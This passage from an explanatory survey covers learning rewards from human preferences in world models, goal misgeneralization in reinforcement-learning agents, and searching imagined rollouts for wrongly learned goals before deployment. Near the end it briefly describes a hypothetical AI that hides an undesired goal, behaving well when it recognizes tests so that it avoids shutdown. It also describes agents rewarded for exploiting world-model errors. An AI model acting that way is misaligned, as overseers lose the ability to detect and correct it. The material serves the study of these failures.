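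Errors in the world model can also end up in the labels. Contractors had instructions to draw zero whenever the image was too distorted to interpret. This rule is sensible, but it gives a fall that turns into a blur the same label as an empty stretch of floor.

### Let people create and compare the trajectories

Searching for informative trajectories takes a lot of computing time, and the user must be available for every cycle. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) lets the user create the trajectories instead. The user drives a car inside a learned simulator for a few minutes, including off the road and into obstacles. The software then shows pairs of short clips from these drives, and the user says which is better and whether safety is the reason.

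If the reward model gives the clips total rewards R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the user prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Training moves this probability towards a target that depends on the reason. With the example weights that Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest, the target is 0.75 for an ordinary preference, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 between the totals. If the other clip is unsafe, the target is 1, so training keeps pushing the totals farther apart. In experiments with real users, creating the clips this way greatly reduced the amount of computation, and giving safety reasons could make the deployed car significantly safer. Emphasizing one kind of safety sometimes reduced performance or another kind of safety.

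People can also correct a reward in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people watched a simulated robot arm move in ways they didn't want and told it what to change. The system had learned each person's reward by the last correction.

All these methods assume that the imagined trajectory is at least roughly possible. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes what can go wrong when it isn't. Suppose one imagined trajectory reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps to go around the wall. A person asked which is better may choose the shortcut, and training on that answer rewards the agent for exploiting an error in the world model.

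Their solution is to ask which trajectory is more realistic and use the answer to correct the world model. With 1,600 such comparisons, concentrated where the model was most uncertain, the share of correctly predicted moves in a 10-by-10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. Each comparison carries little information, though. A model learned from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match one learned from 1,000 observed moves. A program with access to the true rules supplied the answers, so it is unclear how well people would do. Asking about realism before preference would be a sensible precaution in any of these methods.

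### Select an action from imagined futures

A system can also correct a robot's behaviour without changing its reward or policy. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm whose policy turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The policy proposes five sequences of ten actions, and the system adds eight simple movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper. A world model predicts the result of each of the 13 candidates, a separate value model scores how much progress the predicted images show, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring candidate.

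With unfamiliar objects, the policy alone succeeded in 23.75% of 80 trials, and the full system in 66.25%. Choosing among only the policy's own proposals gave 42.5%. Choosing at random from all 13 candidates gave 0%, so the improvement depends on the scores and not just on having more options. In cluttered scenes, the robot reached for the object named in the instruction 56.25% of the time, up from 38.75%. *DreamDojo* (2026) reports that, with another robot world model, selecting proposals with a value model nearly doubled the success rate compared with selecting from them at random.

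The correction lasts only while the selection system is running, because it doesn't change the policy. It also fails when none of the candidates is good, or when two outcomes look alike from the single camera and the value model scores the wrong one higher. Each selection takes about 13 seconds. However, the imagined futures are decision-time rollouts, so a log of them and their scores can explain the system's choices.

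In both systems, a value model chooses among the imagined futures. Kazantzidis and colleagues come closer to giving people that role, but their users compare imagined clips to train a reward model before the car drives, not to choose its next move. For a slow robot, a person could plausibly choose between two or three imagined futures in 13 seconds. People rarely corrected the crashes in Gajcin and Dusparic's study, so researchers should first compare people's choices with the value model's, using the real outcomes to decide which were better.

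## Search imagined trajectories for a wrongly learned goal before deployment

People can correct a robot's behaviour only after noticing that something is wrong with it, and a robot that has learned the wrong goal may behave perfectly until its surroundings change. Suppose the charger stood at the far end of the building throughout training, and someone then moves it to an alcove along the corridor. The robot steers around a trolley but drives past the alcove and parks where the charger used to be, because it learned to go to that place rather than to the charger.

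### Wrong goals and plain incompetence

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that training did not distinguish from the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known example is the platform game CoinRun, where the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward, 10, for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

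The score alone might not reveal a wrongly learned goal. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and the baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Because an agent can run into the coin by accident, the trained agent's score could be mistaken for that of an agent that seeks the coin but isn't very good at getting it. According to the paper, the trained agent's small lead plausibly came from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

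*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general definition. An agent is capable of a task in a given setting if a little tuning would make it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the agent is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal.

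One of their examples shows the difference between a wrong goal and incompetence. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated skilfully around the obstacles but followed the bot and kept incurring penalties. It did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its own rewards.

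Langosco and colleagues also quantify this distinction by comparing how probable a trajectory is under a mixture of agents that each pursue some goal and under a mixture of undirected policies. If the reward is low but the goal-directed mixture fits better on average, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, the probability that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999. For a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

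### Why ordinary rollouts cannot reveal it

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines which situations, or levels, matter by comparing the true goal with a proxy, a rival goal that an agent might learn instead. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal. The robot's world is non-distinguishing when the charger is at the far end of the building, but moving the charger to the alcove makes it distinguishing.

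If every training level is non-distinguishing, an agent with the wrong goal can take the same actions and earn the same rewards as one with the right goal. Watching a million rollouts wouldn't tell the two agents apart, and neither would an ordinary what-if rollout. If someone forces the CoinRun agent to step left, it will presumably turn round and run right, towards both the coin and the wall. The explanation "It is going for the coin" fits both the original trajectory and the what-if one, but it is false. An imagined goal state, like those from Wenninghoff's prototype, wouldn't settle it either, because it would show the agent beside both the coin and the wall.

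A few training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy may not be enough to correct the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the proxy can come within α of the best average return. With α = 0.001, pursuing the proxy lowers the average return by at most 0.001, a gap that training may never eliminate. At that share, a viewer who watches 100 random rollouts has only about a 10% chance of seeing a distinguishing level.

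The agent's value estimates can be just as misleading. Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun critic's values for 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference. But the critic's values implied a different goal from the policy's. They were highest just before the end wall, so someone reading them would have expected the agent to stop there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

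### A procedure for the search

1. **State the intended goal and its rivals.** Write each one as a score that a program or a person can work out from a trajectory. Good candidates for rivals are things that always accompanied reward in training, such as a place, a direction, a colour or a companion.
2. **Find situations where the goals call for different behaviour.** A coin high above the direct route is better than one lying on it, because the agent can't collect it by accident.
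3. **Reach or construct the situation.** Steer the agent there from an ordinary state, or edit the simulator or world model.
4. **Roll the policy out.** Let it choose its own actions for long enough to achieve any of the goals.
5. **Judge which goal the behaviour serves.** Score the trajectory under every goal. The robot that drives past the alcove gets −4 for reaching the charger, out of a possible 8. If parking at the old spot earned the 10 instead, it would get 6.0, the best possible average. A low score under every goal suggests incompetence.
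6. **Confirm hits in the real environment,** or in the best simulator available.

Different wrongly learned goals may need different situations to reveal them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it had mostly learned to seek the colour. Moving the yellow line around the maze would not have shown this.

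Forcing an action can help with the fifth step. If the robot drives past the alcove, an engineer can turn it towards the charger and return control to the policy. If the robot then docks, it evidently can dock. If it backs out and continues to the far end, it is pursuing a different goal or has never learned to dock from that side.

The rollouts may also need to be longer than the training episodes. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes in which it could collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. A 25-step rollout would have hidden this goal, which the longer episodes exposed without any edits to the environment.

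### Ways of finding distinguishing situations

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* runs the agent's policy in the training environment, hands control to an exploratory policy at a random moment for a fixed number of steps, and then returns control to the agent. The resulting states are all reachable. This method suits an agent that may behave strangely in an unfamiliar room, but it wouldn't find the CoinRun agent's goal, because no sequence of actions in a training level moves the coin.

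A generative model can draw situations that an agent has never reached. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained one on 10,000 frames of an agent's own play, then searched for images in which even the agent's best action had a low estimated value. They tried this on a driving agent that had trained among pedestrians who crossed carefully. The images contained other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned how serious hitting a person would be. When they tested it among pedestrians who crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

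The clue was that the images didn't show people stepping in front of the car. This is hard to interpret because the generator had seldom seen such scenes in its training frames and may have been unable to draw them. The test with distracted pedestrians provided the real evidence. The search also relies on the agent's own value estimates, and the CoinRun critic would not have marked a missed coin as a loss.

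Adversarial search looks for failures directly. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. The typical humanoid agent fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, too rarely to train a failure predictor, so they trained one on data from earlier, weaker versions of each agent. They then repeatedly drew a batch of starting situations and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes to find a failure for driving, and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid.

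These savings are large, but the method draws its situations from the training distribution. If the coin never moves in training, the search won't find a level where it has moved. The weaker agents don't help, because whenever they reached the end of a CoinRun level they also reached the coin. Adversarial search is useful when situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrongly learned one are rare in training, but they must occur there.

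Environment design can also create new situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. For the robot with the charger in the alcove, regret is 8 − (−4) = 12. Their method collects high-regret levels and trains the agent on them, and a more advanced version also edits them to make similar ones. They tested it in three maze games, including one where a mouse should find cheese that is usually in the corner.

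With ordinary training, agents in two of the games reliably learned the right goal only when about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third game, about 1% was enough. (In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement from 2%.) The best regret-seeking method worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it worked only if it could create them by editing levels.

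That version calculated the best possible return exactly. The practical version used the highest return the agent had achieved in the level, and in a game about keys and chests it did worse than ordinary training. This estimate would be useless for auditing a finished agent. If the policy always drives past the alcove, its highest return equals its usual return, so the estimated regret is zero. An auditor needs a planner or a second agent to find the best possible return.

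| Method | What it can change | Could it expose the CoinRun agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Where the agent is | No, because its actions can't move the coin |
| Generated states | Anything the generator can draw | Only if it can draw the coin elsewhere and the search doesn't rely on the agent's critic |
| Adversarial search | Which training situations to test | Only if some training levels have a moved coin |
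| Regret-seeking design | The levels themselves | Yes, if it can move the coin and estimate the best return |

### Whether people learn from more varied rollouts

Finding a revealing rollout helps only if the viewer understands it. *Counterfactual Trajectories* tested this with people recruited online and an agent in a grid of four connected rooms. Each participant watched ten videos of the agent in the training environment. One group saw random runs, another saw runs containing the moments when the policy was most certain of its action, and the third saw runs that began wherever the exploratory policy had taken the agent.

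In one task, people saw the agent start in a different room, where it usually failed, and picked which of three videos showed what it really did next. In the other, they predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given starting point.

| Videos | Picked the real continuation | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4.0% (10 people) | 63.2% (19 people) |
| Most certain moments | 14.6% (10 people) | 64.1% (17 people) |
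| Runs after exploration | 36.4% (10 people) | 69.0% (21 people) |

The 36.4% is significantly better than the other two results in its column, but only slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The more varied videos apparently kept people from being misled but taught them little else. People who had seen only the training room presumably expected the agent to succeed everywhere, and one of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded.

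The predictions of success did not differ significantly. The scores may also overstate how good the predictions were, because each agent in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored about 75%.

The groups were very small, and the explorer had an unfair advantage because the researchers programmed it to pick any reachable position at random and walk there. This is easy in a small grid and much harder in a real building. The researchers also never asked participants what the agent's goal was. The results support showing people varied situations, but not relying on people to spot a wrong goal unaided. A program that scores each rollout under the rival goals would be a sensible addition.

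### Searching inside a learned world model

Researchers can use a learned world model to test an agent in situations that would be expensive or dangerous to set up. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) edited images of scenes to add hazards and used a video model to predict what a robot would do. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The imagined robot moved towards the block and touched the hand. The researchers rebuilt such scenes with real props and observed the unsafe behaviours that the model had predicted. This is the best evidence so far that the approach can work, though touching the hand may show a lack of caution rather than a wrongly learned goal.

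Results from 2026 are less encouraging. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran robot policies in seven learned world models and compared their failures with those in a conventional simulator. They chose 60 pairs of scenes in which a small change to an object's position, orientation or size had made a policy much less successful. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model understated the effect. Because the pairs were chosen for their large effects, the models had more room to understate than to overstate, but some errors were extreme. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

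A search for a wrongly learned goal works by changing the scene, so a model that understates the effects of those changes will make the agent look more robust than it is.

The models were also unreliable at separating the kinds of failure that the search has to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues distinguished planning failures, such as going for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The models were off by an average of between 15.9 and 33.5 percentage points on how often each kind occurred, compared with 6.1 when the researchers reran the simulator. In one example, the real policy grasped a cloth and dropped it, while the imagined robot tried to grasp the basket. Someone who saw only the imagined version would mistake this execution failure for a wrong goal.

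### When the model shares the agent's blind spot

The most serious problem arises when the world model and the policy learned from the same data. If a model of CoinRun was trained only on ordinary levels, its training data contains no images of a coin away from the wall. When it generates a trajectory from an edited image, it may remove the coin or put it back in its usual place, much as Hansen and Wang's model gave an unfamiliar maze the walls of a familiar one. The imagined agent then runs to the end, reaches the coin and passes the test.

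*AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models on new combinations of states and actions that arise when an agent pursues a new goal. It finds that prediction remains difficult even when the training data covered the states and actions separately. It also warns about models that learn shortcuts from the behaviour of the policy that generated their data. In CoinRun, for example, a model might assume that the agent always runs right.

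A model that draws the scene correctly may still predict reward for the wrong event. In the robot's training data, reaching the charger and reaching the far end always happened together, so the data don't establish which one earned the reward. Suppose the model learned to reward the far end. With the charger in the alcove, it predicts a total reward of 6.0 for driving past it and none for stopping there. Because the model rewards the same wrong goal that the robot learned, the robot's behaviour looks optimal, its estimated regret is 0 instead of 12, and the search finds nothing.

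Better predictions of movement don't solve this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planning agent has a biased reward model, improving its model of the world could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Vakalis's audit can check whether the imagined effects of actions are right, but someone has to run it in the edited scenes.

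The search should therefore never rely on the learned reward alone to judge trajectories. A program can check whether the robot touches the charger in the imagined frames, or people can label the frames, as in ReQueST. It also helps to train the world model on more varied data than the policy received, including scenes with the charger in odd places.

Developers can test the whole search on a robot deliberately trained to have the wrong goal. They train a second robot with a reward for reaching the far end, move the charger in a simulator or test building, and confirm that this robot ignores it. They then run the search on that robot inside the world model. If the search doesn't find the wrong goal, its result for the real robot can't be trusted.

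### When the search finds the model's mistakes

A search that optimizes for failure will also find places where the world model is wrong. Suppose the robot would really fail in 10 of 10,000 scenes, and the model correctly predicts 8 of these failures. If the model also predicts failure in 30 scenes where the robot would succeed, only 8 of the 38 predicted failures are real. Retraining the robot on the false ones could make it worse.

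*Where World Models Break* (2026) searches, with a limited budget, for valid starting states or opening actions after which a world model makes reproducible errors that persist. An auditor who ran this search first would know which imagined failures to distrust.

Checking hits in the real environment removes the false ones but doesn't recover the two failures that the model missed. The auditor should therefore also run the robot in the real environment on a random sample of the scenes it passed in imagination, to see whether the model is missing failures.

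### What 300 clean rollouts establish

If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, this gives 0.0099, so 300 clean rollouts bound the failure rate at about 1%. At that rate, a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day could still fail on ten of them. Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean rollouts. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid agent, which fell once in 110,000 episodes, would pass a test of 300 episodes 99.7% of the time.

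The rollouts have to be independent. If an engineer runs 30 rollouts in each of 10 scenes, and the robot either always fails in a scene or never does, there are only 10 independent tests, so the bound is 26%.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the scenes came from, as the world model imagines it. If real failures occur at rate p and each has a probability d of appearing in the imagined rollout, the 300 rollouts bound d × p at 1%, so the bound on p is 1% / d. That is 5% if the model reproduces one real failure in five, and effectively no bound if it reproduces one in a hundred. When the policy and the model share a blind spot, d may be zero. The planted fault gives a rough estimate of d, as long as the real robot would fail in similar ways.

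A targeted search deliberately picks difficult scenes, so its failure rate needs correcting to estimate the rate in normal use. Uesato and colleagues weight each failure by how common its scene is in normal use, divided by how often the search picked it. Suppose the charger is out of place on 1% of real trips but in half of 300 test scenes, and the robot fails in 30 of those 150. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.02 / 300 = 0.2%. This calculation requires knowing how often chargers get moved, which is often a guess.

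### What a clean search licenses

After a search finds no failures, an engineer can report that they moved the charger to 300 independently chosen places in the model and the robot went to it every time. Because tests in the same model had already exposed a robot with a planted wrong goal, this result is good evidence against the rival goal of reaching the far end. It justifies moving on to a small, supervised trial in the real building.

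The search doesn't establish that the robot has learned the intended goal, because it tested only the rival goals that someone thought of. Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty. Training always holds many features fixed, and it is hard to anticipate which will matter. They also describe a hypothetical system that pursues an undesired goal but behaves well in training to avoid being shut down. Such a system could behave well in imagined scenes too if it recognized them as tests, and blurred frames would make them easy to recognize. None of the game-playing agents described here is known to do this.

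An ordinary oversight is much more likely for the robot. If a green sign hung above the charger in training, and the engineer moved the two together in all 300 scenes, a robot that follows green signs would have passed every test. Someone should take the sign down before the supervised trial.
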